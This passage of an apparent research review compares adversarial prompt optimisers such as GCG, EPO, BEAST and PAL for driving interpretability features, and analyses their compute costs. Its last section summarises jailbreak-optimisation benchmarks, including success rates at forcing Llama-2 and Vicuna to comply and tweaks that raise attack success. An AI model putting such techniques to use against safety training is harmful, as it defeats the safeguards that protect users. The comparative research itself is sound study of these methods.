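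The choice of layers is an unlikely explanation. ContextBench has no latents from early layers, where GCG does particularly well against BEAST, but Cardoso and colleagues report that EPO underperformed at every layer they tested, including the later ones.

By the same formula, 14 GCG prompts would beat six GCG prompts 70% of the time, about as often as ADAPT beat six. Fourteen GCG prompts wouldn't necessarily match ADAPT on every latent, though, since ADAPT may solve some that GCG almost never does.

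### A near-equal contest on a larger model

No other team appears to have rerun either benchmark, and nobody seems to have compared ADAPT with EPO-Inpainting. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez et al., 2026) comes closest to replicating the GCG and EPO comparison. Its test used Qwen3.6-27B, which is about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B.

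Their targets were whole residual stream vectors, taken from layer 42 at random positions in web documents. For each of 64 such vectors $v$, the optimisers looked for a 32-token prompt that produces a vector pointing in nearly the same direction at some position:

$$f(t) = \max_i \cos(v, h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the residual stream vector at token $i$ of the prompt.

GCG optimised one prompt, scoring 512 candidates in each of 150 steps (76,800 in total). EPO optimised three prompts with different fluency weights, scoring 85 candidates per prompt in each of 300 steps (76,500 in total). Both started from random tokens and ran once per target.

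GCG scored 0.034 higher than EPO on this measure, with a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.067. However, residual stream vectors in a model share a large common component, which makes any two of them look similar. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues subtracted the average vector before computing the cosine, GCG lost its lead, scoring 0.390 to EPO's 0.396, a difference well within the margin of error.

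Neither method had a clear lead when both tried nearly equal numbers of candidates, which supports the idea that the search budget decided the earlier comparisons. The prompts were also almost as long as those on ContextBench, so length alone doesn't make EPO win.

EPO's prompts were far more fluent than GCG's, with an average cross-entropy of 4.9 compared with 13.2, which is about the level of random tokens. EPO lost little or no activation on these targets in exchange.

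GCG and EPO both did much worse than a corpus scan. The best passages in a 10-million-token corpus scored about 0.56 on the same 64 targets. GCG beat them on only 20% of targets, and EPO on 12%. But on ContextBench, EPO beat dataset examples on 95.9% of latents.

The difference between the targets probably explains this. A vector from a real passage reflects many properties, including the passage's subject, grammar, position in the sentence and likely next word. A corpus contains many passages that share most of these properties, while a search from random tokens has to build one by swapping tokens one at a time. An SAE latent usually captures only one such property, so the poor scores on whole vectors are weak evidence about how GCG and EPO would do on latents of the same model.

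De Schamphelaere and colleagues built a proposer called MAEM, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B that takes a direction as input and writes text to activate it. They first trained it on pairs of directions and matching texts, then rewarded it for texts that produced a high cosine in the original model. The best of eight MAEM texts averaged 0.81 across the 64 targets, about twice the score of GCG or EPO. MAEM succeeded where the 2024 attempt to train a proposer for arbitrary features had failed.

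MAEM's lead may not extend to SAE latents. The evaluation of MAEM on SAE latents did not include GCG, and GCG reached higher cosines in an earlier run that used other latents and a different version of the proposer.

### Why the activation ratios differ so much

On ContextBench, prompts within the fluency window produced activations that averaged 3.11 times the dataset maximum for EPO, 3.56 times for EPO-Assist and 3.79 times for EPO-Inpainting. Cardoso and colleagues treat a ratio above 1 as high.

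Part of the gap comes from averaging. If 90 latents had a ratio of 1.2 and ten had a ratio of 20, the average would be 3.08, though most prompts would barely exceed the dataset maximum. The ContextBench results include ratios above 27, and Graham and colleagues give no medians for maximum activation.

Errors in the dataset maximum would inflate the average further. When Graham and colleagues reran Neuronpedia's top examples, some of the ratios were impossible, as low as −3.3 and as high as 35.38.

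Such errors raise the average even when they are equally common in both directions. Suppose every prompt matches the true dataset maximum, but the stored maximum is half the true value for one latent and double it for another. The ratios are then 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 instead of 1. Win rates between optimisers don't have this problem.

The tasks also differed in ways that should raise the ratios on ContextBench. In a 36-token prompt, the activation can peak at any position and have a long context before it, whereas a ten-token prompt read only at the last token has just nine tokens of context. EPO also had more iterations and runs on ContextBench.

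De Schamphelaere and colleagues computed the numerator and denominator with the same code when they tested MAEM on 512 SAE latents of Qwen3.6-27B, so their results suggest what ratios to expect when the two are consistent. The median ratio was 0.88 for the best of eight texts and 0.97 for the best of 64. With eight texts, 30% of latents had an expected ratio above 1. GCG or EPO might well get higher ratios, because MAEM's texts are fluent and the corpus was about twice the size of a typical Neuronpedia sample. Still, a typical ratio near 1 seems a better guide to what a good method achieves than an average above 3.

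### Which kinds of latent are hard

Graham and colleagues found that vocabulary diversity affected the ratio more than density or locality did. The table below combines their results for the 27 types of latent. It uses the method with the highest average for each type and weights each type by its number of latents. It leaves out two latents for which the dataset example won with the impossible ratio of 35.38.

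| | Low, or local | Medium, or regional | High, or global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary diversity | 2.1 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Density | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Locality | 3.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

Diversity probably matters because it affects how far an optimiser can exceed the dataset maximum. If a latent responds to one common word, the corpus already contains that word in thousands of contexts, so an optimiser can only improve the context. When a latent responds to many related terms, an optimiser can pack several into a short prompt, which ordinary text rarely does. A low ratio on a single-word latent may therefore be close to the best possible result rather than a failure of the search.

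The EPO variants gained most from higher diversity. GCG gained less, while GPT-4o and the dataset examples levelled off at low ratios. EPO-Inpainting had the highest average for 14 of the 27 types, EPO-Assist for nine, plain EPO for three and GCG for none. Most types contain only two to four latents, so these counts are weak evidence about any particular type.

Density appears to matter much more when the sample includes very rare latents. De Schamphelaere and colleagues split their 512 latents into four equal groups by how often each fired in the corpus. In the rarest group, the best of eight MAEM texts activated the latent 62% of the time, with a median ratio of 0.23. In the other three groups, it did so 97–98% of the time, with median ratios from 0.89 to 0.94. ContextBench could have missed much of this drop because it leaves out the rarest latents.

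MAEM also often failed on latents that depend on the structure of a text. In a larger sample, the failure rate (the share of latents that none of its eight texts activated) was 38% for templates, 34% for copied text and 25% for lists and tables. It was only 4.5% for latents tied to words and 1.6% for those tied to topics.

These latents can be activated. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues showed a language model 16 corpus passages that activate each latent, at least one of its eight texts worked for 84.5% of the rarest group. The passages show the surrounding structure, which MAEM has to infer from the direction alone. GCG and EPO also start without that information. A ten-token prompt may be too short to contain a list or a repeated passage, so no method might be able to activate such latents with the short prompts in the ADAPT benchmark. GCG and EPO results aren't available for these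 categories.

### Layers, and the latents that only one method solves

Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG had a higher average ratio than BEAST in the first layers they tested, while BEAST's was slightly higher in the last ones. ADAPT matched or beat both in every layer, and its performance varied less with depth.

They classed each result as a success or a failure by its activation rank, to see whether the methods fail on the same latents. They call their cut-off of 5 arbitrary. As written, it counts ranks greater than 5 as successes, but rank 1 is the best, so they presumably meant 5 or better. A prompt would then succeed if it activates the latent more strongly than the fifth-strongest dataset example.

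This cut-off is much stricter for some latents than for others. If the five strongest examples have activations of 40, 39, 39, 38 and 38, a prompt has to exceed 38, which is 95% of the dataset maximum. If they have activations of 40, 30, 22, 15 and 10, it only has to exceed 10, which is 25% of the maximum, so a latent can count as solved even when the prompt activates it far less than the best example does.

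By this measure, GCG and BEAST often succeeded on different latents. GCG solved a significant share that BEAST didn't, mostly in the earlier layers. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the two methods have complementary weaknesses, and that ADAPT does well because it combines beam search with gradient-guided swaps. ADAPT solved many latents that GCG didn't and missed very few that GCG solved.

Some of this disagreement would appear even between two runs of the same algorithm. If each run succeeded on a random half of the latents, the first alone would solve a quarter of them and the second alone another quarter. GCG's results vary considerably between runs, so comparing BEAST with a second set of GCG runs would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

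The trend across layers is better evidence of a real difference, because chance wouldn't concentrate GCG's unique successes in the early layers. The trend also fits each method's weaknesses. Latents in early layers tend to respond to particular tokens, which BEAST may never sample, and GCG's gradient estimate may be less accurate in later layers. Some late latents also represent a word the model is about to predict, and BEAST's plausible text may be good at setting up such predictions.

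The ADAPT benchmark could test this explanation further. Cardoso and colleagues sampled latents evenly by density, diversity and locality, but they report results only by layer. If the explanation is right, the latents that only GCG solves should mostly be local, with low density and diversity, since those are the most likely to depend on one rare token.

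## Compute cost

Most of an optimiser's compute goes to running the model on candidate prompts. The studies of internal features report compute in different units, such as iterations, candidates or seconds. Neither head-to-head study on SAE latents gave every optimiser the same amount of compute. Converting the published settings to FLOPs (floating-point operations) puts the compute figures on one scale.

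### A cost formula

Suppose a search runs for $T$ iterations. In each one it scores $C$ candidates and computes gradients for $G$ prompts. Its total cost is

$$\text{cost} = T\,(C F + G B),$$

where $F$ is the cost of a forward pass and $B$ the cost of a backward pass. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per parameter per token, because each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. For a model with $N$ parameters and a prompt of $n$ tokens,

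$$F \approx 2Nn, \qquad B \approx 4Nn.$$

In training, the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open model for writing code, explains. Prompt search doesn't update the weights, so it needs only the input gradients. Each set of gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. An efficient implementation could therefore reduce $B$ to about $2Nn$. The research group Epoch AI found ratios of backward to forward compute from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on the network and batch size.

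The exact ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass compute makes little difference to these optimisers' total compute. In one EPO iteration with the settings of Thompson and colleagues, eight backward passes use as much compute as 16 forward passes, while scoring the candidates takes 256 forward passes, so the backward passes are only 6% of the total. Thompson and colleagues accordingly attribute EPO's slowness to the forward pass that each candidate needs. Graham and colleagues write that the backward pass dominates EPO's runtime and memory. The memory claim is plausible, because a backward pass needs stored values from every layer, but the runtime claim is hard to reconcile with the FLOP count.

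The formula is a simplification in several ways:

- **Attention.** Comparing tokens with each other adds a cost that grows with prompt length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) treats this as small when the model's vectors have more dimensions than a twelfth of the number of tokens. For a 12-token prompt in Pythia-12B, that means comparing 5,120 with 1.
- **Next-token predictions.** The same paper leaves the embedding matrix out of $N$. In Gemma 2 2B this matrix has about 590 million entries, and the model uses it to turn its final vectors into predictions. An optimiser that needs cross-entropy or logit swaps therefore pays up to 30% more per pass than one that needs only an activation.
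- **Caching.** A candidate shares every token before the swap with its parent, so an optimiser can reuse the stored results for those tokens. With a random swap in a ten-token prompt, it would have to process 5.5 tokens on average, a saving of 45%.
- **Batching.** A GPU is fast only when it has many tokens to process at once. Small batches of short prompts leave much of it idle.
- **Memory.** For 256 prompts of 36 tokens, Gemma 2 2B produces about 2.4 billion next-token scores. Keeping them all at two bytes each takes 4.7 GB, which may force the optimiser to use smaller batches.

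### What the published searches cost

The table applies the formula without caching, counting 12 billion parameters for Pythia-12B and 2 billion for each Gemma model. Each row covers one search for one feature.

| Search | Model | Candidates | Backward passes | FLOPs (quadrillions) | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO, Thompson and colleagues | Pythia-12B | 300 × 8 × 32 = 76,800 | 2,400 | 23.5 | About 200 s, RTX A6000 |
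| EPO, 2024 experiments on SAE latents | Gemma 2B | 750 × 8 × 128 = 768,000 | 6,000 | 62.4 | About 5 min, TPUs |
| EPO, Graham and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 150 × 8 × 32 = 38,400 | 1,200 | 5.9 | 158 s, RTX A6000 |
| GCG, Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 50 × 6 × 32 = 9,600 | 300 | 0.4 | About 80 s, A40 |
| BEAST, Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 10 × 128 × 32 = 40,960 | 0 | 0.9 | About 80 s, A40 |
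| ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | About 43,000 | About 125 | 1.1 | About 80 s, A40 |

Several entries are based on assumptions. Graham and colleagues don't state how many candidates they made from each prompt, so the table uses EPO's original 32. Cardoso and colleagues don't make clear whether GCG's 32 candidates are for each of its six prompts or for all six together. If they are for all six, GCG scored only 1,600 candidates. The product for BEAST is slightly higher than the roughly 37,000 candidates it scored. The ADAPT figure assumes that each of its three beams grows to ten tokens, in which case the beam searches score about 31,000 candidates and the main loop about 12,000.

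The EPO run on Pythia-12B can be used to check the formula. At 23.5 quadrillion FLOPs in 200 seconds, the GPU would have performed about 118 trillion per second, roughly 75% of an RTX A6000's peak for 16-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI measured utilisation between 30% and 75% for most architectures, so the estimate is high but believable.

The other running times track FLOPs only loosely. EPO on Pythia-12B needed about 57 times as many FLOPs as GCG on Gemma 2 2B but took only two and a half times as long. Cardoso and colleagues give a single figure of 80 seconds for all their methods, so GCG may have been faster. If GCG did take 80 seconds, its GPU ran at a few per cent of its peak, and overheads took up most of the time.

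Two EPO searches on the same type of GPU show a similar mismatch between FLOPs and running time. An iteration took about 0.67 seconds in Thompson and colleagues' search and 1.05 seconds in Graham and colleagues' search, even though the iteration in Graham and colleagues' search used about half as many FLOPs.

### Is the cost of the helper models negligible?

Graham and colleagues describe the extra compute for EPO-Assist and EPO-Inpainting as "negligible" because the methods call the helper models only occasionally. They measured 1.05 seconds per EPO step, so 150 steps take 157.5 seconds.

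| Helper | Calls | Seconds per call | Added time | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, every 15 steps | 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 s | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, every 50 steps | 3 | 6.8 | 20.4 s | 13% |

"Negligible" is fair for LLaDA but not quite for GPT-4o, whose calls take as long as 19 more EPO steps would. If the search makes no call after its last step, GPT-4o adds 13.6 seconds, or 9%. Much of this time is spent waiting for a remote service, and a researcher could use it to work on another latent.

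Running time also leaves out memory use and API fees. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at two bytes each, so EPO-Inpainting may need a larger GPU even though it is hardly slower. GPT-4o uses none of the researcher's GPU memory, but each call costs money and uses an unknown number of FLOPs.

### When scanning a corpus is cheaper

Optimisation takes the same amount of compute again for each new feature, whereas one corpus scan covers all of them. Thompson et al. and Cardoso et al. both describe this trade-off, and the compute cost formula gives the number of features at which scanning starts to use less compute.

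Scanning $D$ tokens costs about $2ND$ FLOPs. Let $R$ be the cost of optimising one feature, expressed as the number of tokens the model could process in forward passes for the same FLOPs. Optimising $K$ features then costs $2NRK$, and the two are equal when

$$K = \frac{D}{R}.$$

The model's size cancels out. For EPO on Pythia-12B, each prompt has 12 tokens and each backward pass counts as two forward passes, so

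$$R = 12 \times (76{,}800 + 2 \times 2{,}400) = 979{,}200.$$

Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens for one neuron, which takes as much compute as running EPO on about 510 features. The table gives the break-even point for other searches and for smaller corpora. The 4.7-million-token corpus is a typical Neuronpedia sample.

| Search for each feature | 4.7 million tokens | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
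|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, Cardoso and colleagues | 46 | 980 | 4,900 |
| ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues | 17 | 350 | 1,770 |
| EPO, Thompson and colleagues | 5 | 100 | 510 |
| EPO, three runs, Graham and colleagues | 1 | 23 | 110 |

Scanning a small corpus can take less compute than optimising prompts. Graham and colleagues ran EPO three times per latent, which took about as many FLOPs as a whole Neuronpedia scan. Running ADAPT on the 486 latents in its benchmark took roughly 29 times as much compute as such a scan. Optimisation most clearly saves compute when a researcher cares about a few features and would otherwise have to scan a very large corpus, for example because the features are rare.

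These figures assume that both methods use the same model, that the researcher knows all the features before scanning, and that reading them off takes no extra compute. In practice, reading SAE latents takes some. One encoder for Gemma 2 2B has about 38 million weights, so it adds 2% to the compute for a scan, and encoders for all 26 layers would add about half. However, a scan should use a GPU more efficiently than an optimiser, because it can process long passages in full batches, while an optimiser has to finish one step before it can begin the next. Scanning would therefore probably start to save time at a smaller number of features than the number at which it starts to save compute.

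If researchers discover a feature after the scan, they have to scan again unless they stored the model's vectors. Storing one layer's vectors for 100 million tokens of Pythia-12B takes about a terabyte at two bytes per number. Optimisation is therefore more attractive for directions that researchers are still revising, such as probes they retrain repeatedly.

### Choosing what to hold equal

A comparison of optimisers has to hold some budget fixed, and the choice can decide the winner.

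Comparing optimisers at equal iteration counts favours those that do more computation per iteration. On ContextBench, EPO's population of eight let it score eight times as many candidates as GCG in the same 150 iterations.

Comparing optimisers at an equal number of candidates ignores the length of the prompts and the compute needed to produce them. In the ADAPT benchmark, BEAST scored about four times as many candidates as GCG but used only 2.2 times as many FLOPs, because most of its candidates were shorter than ten tokens and it needed no backward passes. Cardoso and colleagues gave BEAST a large beam partly because it needs no backward passes.

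BEAST adds one token to a prompt that the model has already processed, so with caching the model processes only one new token per candidate. If both methods cached everything they could, BEAST would go from using more FLOPs than GCG to using about a third fewer. GCG beat BEAST on 56.4% of latents. Its lead should widen if both methods tested the same number of candidates, because that would cut BEAST's search to about a quarter of its size. If both instead used the same FLOPs with caching, BEAST could search more and might erase the lead.

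Without caching, ADAPT used about 2.8 times as many FLOPs as GCG, enough for GCG to optimise 17 prompts instead of six. GCG would be expected to match ADAPT's win rate with 14 independent prompts, so the benchmark doesn't establish that ADAPT is a better use of compute than running GCG more times, although caching would narrow the difference in compute. Running GCG with 17 prompts on the same latents would be a simple test.

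Giving each optimiser equal time reflects how long a researcher has to wait, but the results also depend on the quality of the code. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their version of GCG and nanoGCG, a popular implementation, for 500 steps with identical settings on the same type of GPU. The two reached similar losses, but their version took about 60 minutes and nanoGCG took 149. With a one-hour limit, nanoGCG would have completed only about 200 steps. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the difference to engineering details, such as nanoGCG repeatedly clearing the GPU's memory cache.

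Comparing optimisers at equal FLOPs removes the effects of hardware and code, but it also hides differences in how efficiently each program uses the hardware. The same number of FLOPs would take 2.5 times as long for a program at the low end of Epoch AI's range of utilisation as for one at the high end. Optimisers with the same FLOP limit may also use different amounts of compute. In the jailbreak benchmark by Ben-Tov and Sharif, some optimisers, including beam search, stopped before using a tenth of their limit. They could have used the rest for new searches with different random draws.

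The count should also include every model involved. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) follows this rule for jailbreaks, but notes that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would appear to use zero FLOPs. Activation studies have the same problem. GPT-4o's prompts on ContextBench depended on examples from a corpus scan that someone else had run. MAEM, the proposer trained for Qwen3.6-27B, can write a prompt in one pass, but only after training that an ordinary optimiser doesn't need. For both the scan and the training, the compute per feature falls as more features share it.

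A fair comparison would plot each optimiser's best activation so far against its cumulative FLOPs, and report hardware and running time separately. Unlike a comparison at a single compute budget, this plot would also show whether one method is better for short searches and another for long ones.

### Counting tokens for language-model proposers

Steps are an especially poor unit of compute for language-model proposers, because the amount of text per step varies so much. *CAPO* (2025) compares methods that rewrite task instructions. On news article classification, the same budget of input tokens allowed one method about 19 steps and CAPO over 70. CAPO saves tokens by abandoning weak instructions before testing them on every example. An activation search can't save tokens this way, because it gets a prompt's full score from a single forward pass.

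Proposers that learn from feedback become more expensive as they go. Suppose each round adds $r$ tokens of prompts and scores, and the model rereads the whole history every time. After $k$ rounds it has processed

$$r + 2r + \dots + kr = \frac{r\,k(k+1)}{2}$$

tokens. With 1,000 tokens per round, ten rounds take 55,000 tokens, compared with 10,000 for ten independent attempts of the same size. Caching the history can reduce the difference.

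Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, measured token use in program search, where a language model repeatedly edits its best programs. They analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, using GPT-5 mini, and compared them with programs that the model wrote from the task description alone. An evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, about six times as many as a program written from the description. Comparing equal numbers of proposals therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

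With equal tokens and without programs that exploited flaws in the scoring, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than the independent score in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, it was 23–28% higher. Oved and colleagues conclude that most of evolution's advantage disappears, but the token budget explains only part of this. The largest drop, from 5.06 times the independent score to 1.02, came from disqualifying a program that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions. With such programs removed, matching tokens reduced the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, and from 1.31 to 1.30 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

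Counting model calls is a poor substitute for counting tokens, because an evolutionary call used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as an independent one. Matching the number of calls barely changed the average ratio.

Independent sampling gained little from its larger budget because its best scores had nearly levelled off on most tasks. Matching budgets could matter more for SAE latents than it did for programs, because results for latents vary so much between runs.

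Token counts can misrepresent compute when models differ in size. LLaDA, for example, uses four times as many FLOPs per token as Gemma 2 2B. If each GPT-4o call in EPO-Assist used 2,000 tokens, three calls would use 6,000, less than half a per cent of the tokens that Gemma processed in the same run. But if GPT-4o used 100 billion parameters per token, those calls would add about 20% to the FLOPs. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so the actual figure is unknown, and a study that uses such a model can report only its tokens and their price.

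GPT-4o did poorly as a one-shot proposer, but it wrote only six texts per latent, while EPO scored about 115,000 candidates over three runs. By the same arithmetic, a model with 100 billion parameters could use EPO's FLOPs to write roughly 1,700 texts of 50 tokens each, if it had to read its instructions only once. Many of those texts would resemble each other, but the best of 1,700 would be a much more even match for EPO than the best of six.

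## What carries over from jailbreak optimisation

Researchers have tested these optimisers far more thoroughly on jailbreaks than on activations. Whether the jailbreak results carry over depends on why the better methods outperformed the others.

GCG became the default after a 2023 comparison in which Zou and colleagues gave it and AutoPrompt the same settings: a 20-token string, 512 candidates per step, a shortlist of 256 tokens per position and 500 steps. The main difference was that each AutoPrompt step drew its candidates from one position, while each GCG step drew them from all 20. The table gives success rates over 100 targets of each kind.

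| Target | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact string | Vicuna-7B | 25% | 88% |
| An exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3% | 57% |
| Any response that complies | Vicuna-7B | 95% | 99% |
| Any response that complies | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45% | 56% |

GCG's lead was large when only one output counted as a success and much smaller when many did. The choice of optimiser therefore seems to matter most when few prompts meet the target, so it should matter more for a latent that responds to one rare word than for one that responds to a whole topic.

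### Fourteen optimisers with the same compute limit

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a much broader comparison with their framework, TROPT. They tested 14 optimisers on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 26B. They used 15 instructions with three random seeds for each model, making 180 tasks. Every search began from 20 random tokens and could use up to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs, about as many as one run of GCG in its original configuration. They ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 on each task by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks.

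| Optimiser | Mean rank | How it shortlists tokens | Candidates per step | Steps needed to score 256,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | About 3 | Gradient | 128 | 2,000 |
| MAC | About 3.5 | Running average of gradients | 256 | 1,000 |
| GCG | About 4.5 | Gradient | 512 | 500 |
| RAL | About 5 | Random numbers | 32 | 8,000 |

HotFlip, which never checks its estimates by running the model, came last by a wide margin. The relaxation methods GBDA and PEZ also did poorly, as did two forms of beam search, BEAST and AdvDecoding. AdvDecoding takes its tokens from a second language model. AutoPrompt, ARCA, QCG, random search and GASLITE all did better than these five. GASLITE averages gradients as ARCA does but changes several tokens per step.

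Two optimisers differ significantly in this benchmark if their mean ranks are at least 1.48 apart. That threshold comes from the Nemenyi test,

$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{K(K+1)}{6N}},$$

with $K = 14$ optimisers, $N = 180$ tasks and a constant $q$ of about 3.35. PAL's lead over GCG just passes it, and MAC's does not. However, the test treats all 180 tasks as independent, although every instruction appears three times per model with different seeds. Averaging over the seeds first would leave 60 tasks and raise the threshold to about 2.56. PAL's lead would then have to grow to stay significant.

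The broad order of the optimisers is more reliable. Ranking them by how well their prompts worked as jailbreaks gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90.

### What PAL and MAC change

MAC adds momentum to GCG. Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, replace the current gradient $g_t$ with a running average,

$$\bar{g}_t = \mu\,\bar{g}_{t-1} + (1 - \mu)\,g_t,$$

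and build the shortlist from $\bar{g}_t$. With $\mu = 0.6$, the current gradient has a weight of 40%, the previous one 24% and the one before that 14%. This resembles ARCA's averaging, except that the gradients come from prompts the search has already visited, so they take no extra compute.

In tests of only 20 steps, momentum helped little when each string was optimised for a single instruction. Success rose from 75.0% to 76.0% on Vicuna-7B and from 83.8% to 87.2% on Mistral-7B. When one string had to work for 20 instructions, success rose by about three points on Mistral and from 38.1% to 48.6% on Vicuna, but each Vicuna figure is an average of only five runs, with standard deviations of about 9 and 15 points.

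Momentum is more clearly useful when the prompt is optimised over several instructions, because each update uses the gradient for a different instruction and averaging keeps what those gradients have in common. Driving a feature is closer to the single-instruction case, since the objective is the same at every step. Under the maximum readout, averaging could even misdirect the search, because older gradients may have been computed for a peak that has since moved to another token.

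*PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024) also tested adding momentum to GCG. It lowered success on Llama-2-7B from 56% to 46% at 500 steps and made no difference at 1,000. The paper's formula omits the factor $(1 - \mu)$, but this can't explain the disagreement because the factor scales every token's score equally. The disagreement may be due to chance, since ten percentage points is only five of the 50 targets.

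PAL was their method for models that don't expose gradients, and it takes the gradients from a second, open model. Ben-Tov and Sharif let the target model play both parts. What remains is GCG with fewer candidates per step and two changes to the sampling:

- The search never scores the same prompt twice.
- It draws extra candidates, so that every batch is full after it has discarded invalid ones. The original GCG code loses 5–10% of each batch this way.

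These look like housekeeping, but adding them to an otherwise improved GCG raised success from 76% to 88% after 1,000 steps.

These fixes may help less when the target is an activation. Candidates are often discarded because their text would split into different tokens if someone typed it in. An activation search that feeds tokens straight to the model can skip that check, so it has no discarded candidates to replace. Duplicates are also rarer in small searches. GCG's 512 draws from a pool of 5,120 swaps include about 25 duplicates on average, while Cardoso and colleagues' 32 draws from a pool of the same size include about 0.1. Refusing to revisit prompts should matter more in long searches over very short prompts, where Christian and colleagues saw GCG return to the same prompts repeatedly.

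The number of candidates scored per step also complicates the comparison. PAL ranked ahead of MAC, and MAC ahead of GCG, which is also their order from fewest candidates per step to most. Scoring fewer candidates allows more steps for the same compute. Ben-Tov and Sharif built a hybrid, McPAL, that adds MAC's momentum to PAL's settings. Its mean rank was 3.26, against 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC, but the three are statistically tied. Momentum therefore seems to add little to PAL, and some of MAC's advantage over GCG may come from its smaller batches. However, Sitawarin and colleagues varied the batch size of PAL and RAL and found no clear relationship with success. Running GCG with 128 candidates per step would test whether batch size contributes to the gap between MAC and GCG.

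### How random numbers matched a gradient

RAL, which is PAL without the gradient, came within about half a rank of GCG, so it is unclear whether the gradient helps.

Results from the same benchmark suggest that it does. PAL, RAL's closest relative, finished about two ranks higher, more than the threshold of 1.48. RAL also scores only 32 candidates per step, compared with GCG's 512, so it moves to a new prompt 16 times as often for the same compute. RAL and GCG tied, but RAL took many poorly informed steps while GCG took fewer, better informed ones.

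Sitawarin and colleagues tested their improved GCG with and without gradients at a fixed batch size. After 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 78% of targets without gradients and 94% with them (88% in another of the paper's tables). Gradients therefore raised the success rate by 10 to 16 percentage points, which fits their description of the gradient as "only moderately useful". They point out that the gradient-free version also beat the original GCG's 56%, but it had an easier objective, and the original GCG reached 76% with that change alone.

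Random swaps work on jailbreaks because a fair number of them lower the loss. If 5% do, a batch of 32 has an 81% chance of containing at least one such swap. The share of helpful swaps will be much smaller late in a search, but RAL can take thousands of steps.

Some latents are much harder to activate with random swaps. If a Gemma 2 2B latent needs one particular token in the last of ten positions, 256,000 random swaps would succeed only about 10% of the time. With the same number of candidates, GCG is almost certain to find the token if the gradient keeps it on the shortlist. The gradient could therefore help much more here than on jailbreaks, but its estimates are noisy on SAE latents, so the token may not make the shortlist.

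For latents that respond to a broad topic, many swaps should each help a little, so RAL might do about as well as GCG. In the closest evidence, Saini and colleagues tested random swaps in EPO and found that gradient-guided swaps did better, but they measured the model's answers, not the activation.

### The same ranking on embedding models

Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the benchmark on embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for use in search engines. The optimiser appended 30 tokens to a passage and tried to bring its vector $h$ close to the average vector $v$ of a set of queries, as measured by

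$$\cos(v, h) = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}.$$

This objective is the activation of a direction divided by length, so it is much closer to feature activation than the probability of a response is. Four models, eight topics and three seeds gave 96 tasks. The optimisers' mean ranks on these tasks correlated at 0.94 with their mean ranks on jailbreaks. PAL again led with a mean rank of 2.31, followed by MAC at 2.48 and GCG at 3.14.

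This is the best evidence that jailbreak results are informative about activations. It supports the broad ranking of optimisers more than the order among the best ones. With fewer tasks, the significance threshold rises to 2.03 ranks, and the gap between GCG and PAL is well below that. A correlation over 14 optimisers can also be high mainly because the weak ones rank low in both comparisons.

An embedding is also an easier target than many latents, because nearly any change to the text moves the vector a little and so gives the search feedback. An embedding resembles the random directions that Thompson and colleagues used, or the whole residual stream vectors of De Schamphelaere and colleagues. The embedding test has no target comparable to a latent that is off for almost all text.

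### Why beam search did better on latents

Beam search appears to be the exception to this agreement. BEAST was among the weaker methods on jailbreaks, and the high correlation suggests that it trailed on embedding models too. On SAE latents, however, it nearly matched GCG. The budgets explain much of this difference.

| Test | GCG candidates | BEAST candidates | BEAST as a share of GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
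| Jailbreaks, Ben-Tov and Sharif | About 256,000 | About 4,300 | 1.7% |
| SAE latents, Cardoso and colleagues | 9,600 | About 37,000 | 385% |

BEAST stops when its prompt reaches full length, even if compute remains. Ben-Tov and Sharif used its published settings, a beam of 15 with 15 continuations each, for both jailbreaks and embedding models. On embedding models, BEAST would have scored about 6,500 candidates against GCG's 179,000. Neither result shows how BEAST would perform with a larger beam. To score as many candidates as GCG did on jailbreaks, it would need a beam of about 400 with 32 continuations each.

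GCG's own budget also matters. Ben-Tov and Sharif recomputed the ranking using the best prompt each optimiser had found at three earlier points in the search.

| FLOPs used | Approximate GCG candidates | Correlation with the full-budget ranking |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 85,000 | 0.98 |
| $3 \times 10^{16}$ | 26,000 | 0.91 |
| $10^{16}$ | 8,500 | 0.58 |

Both beam searches rank higher at the smallest budget than at larger ones, because they reach a low loss quickly and then level off. They remain behind PAL, RAL and MAC at this budget. GCG, which has taken only about 17 steps by then, is not listed among the methods ahead of them, so they may have overtaken it.

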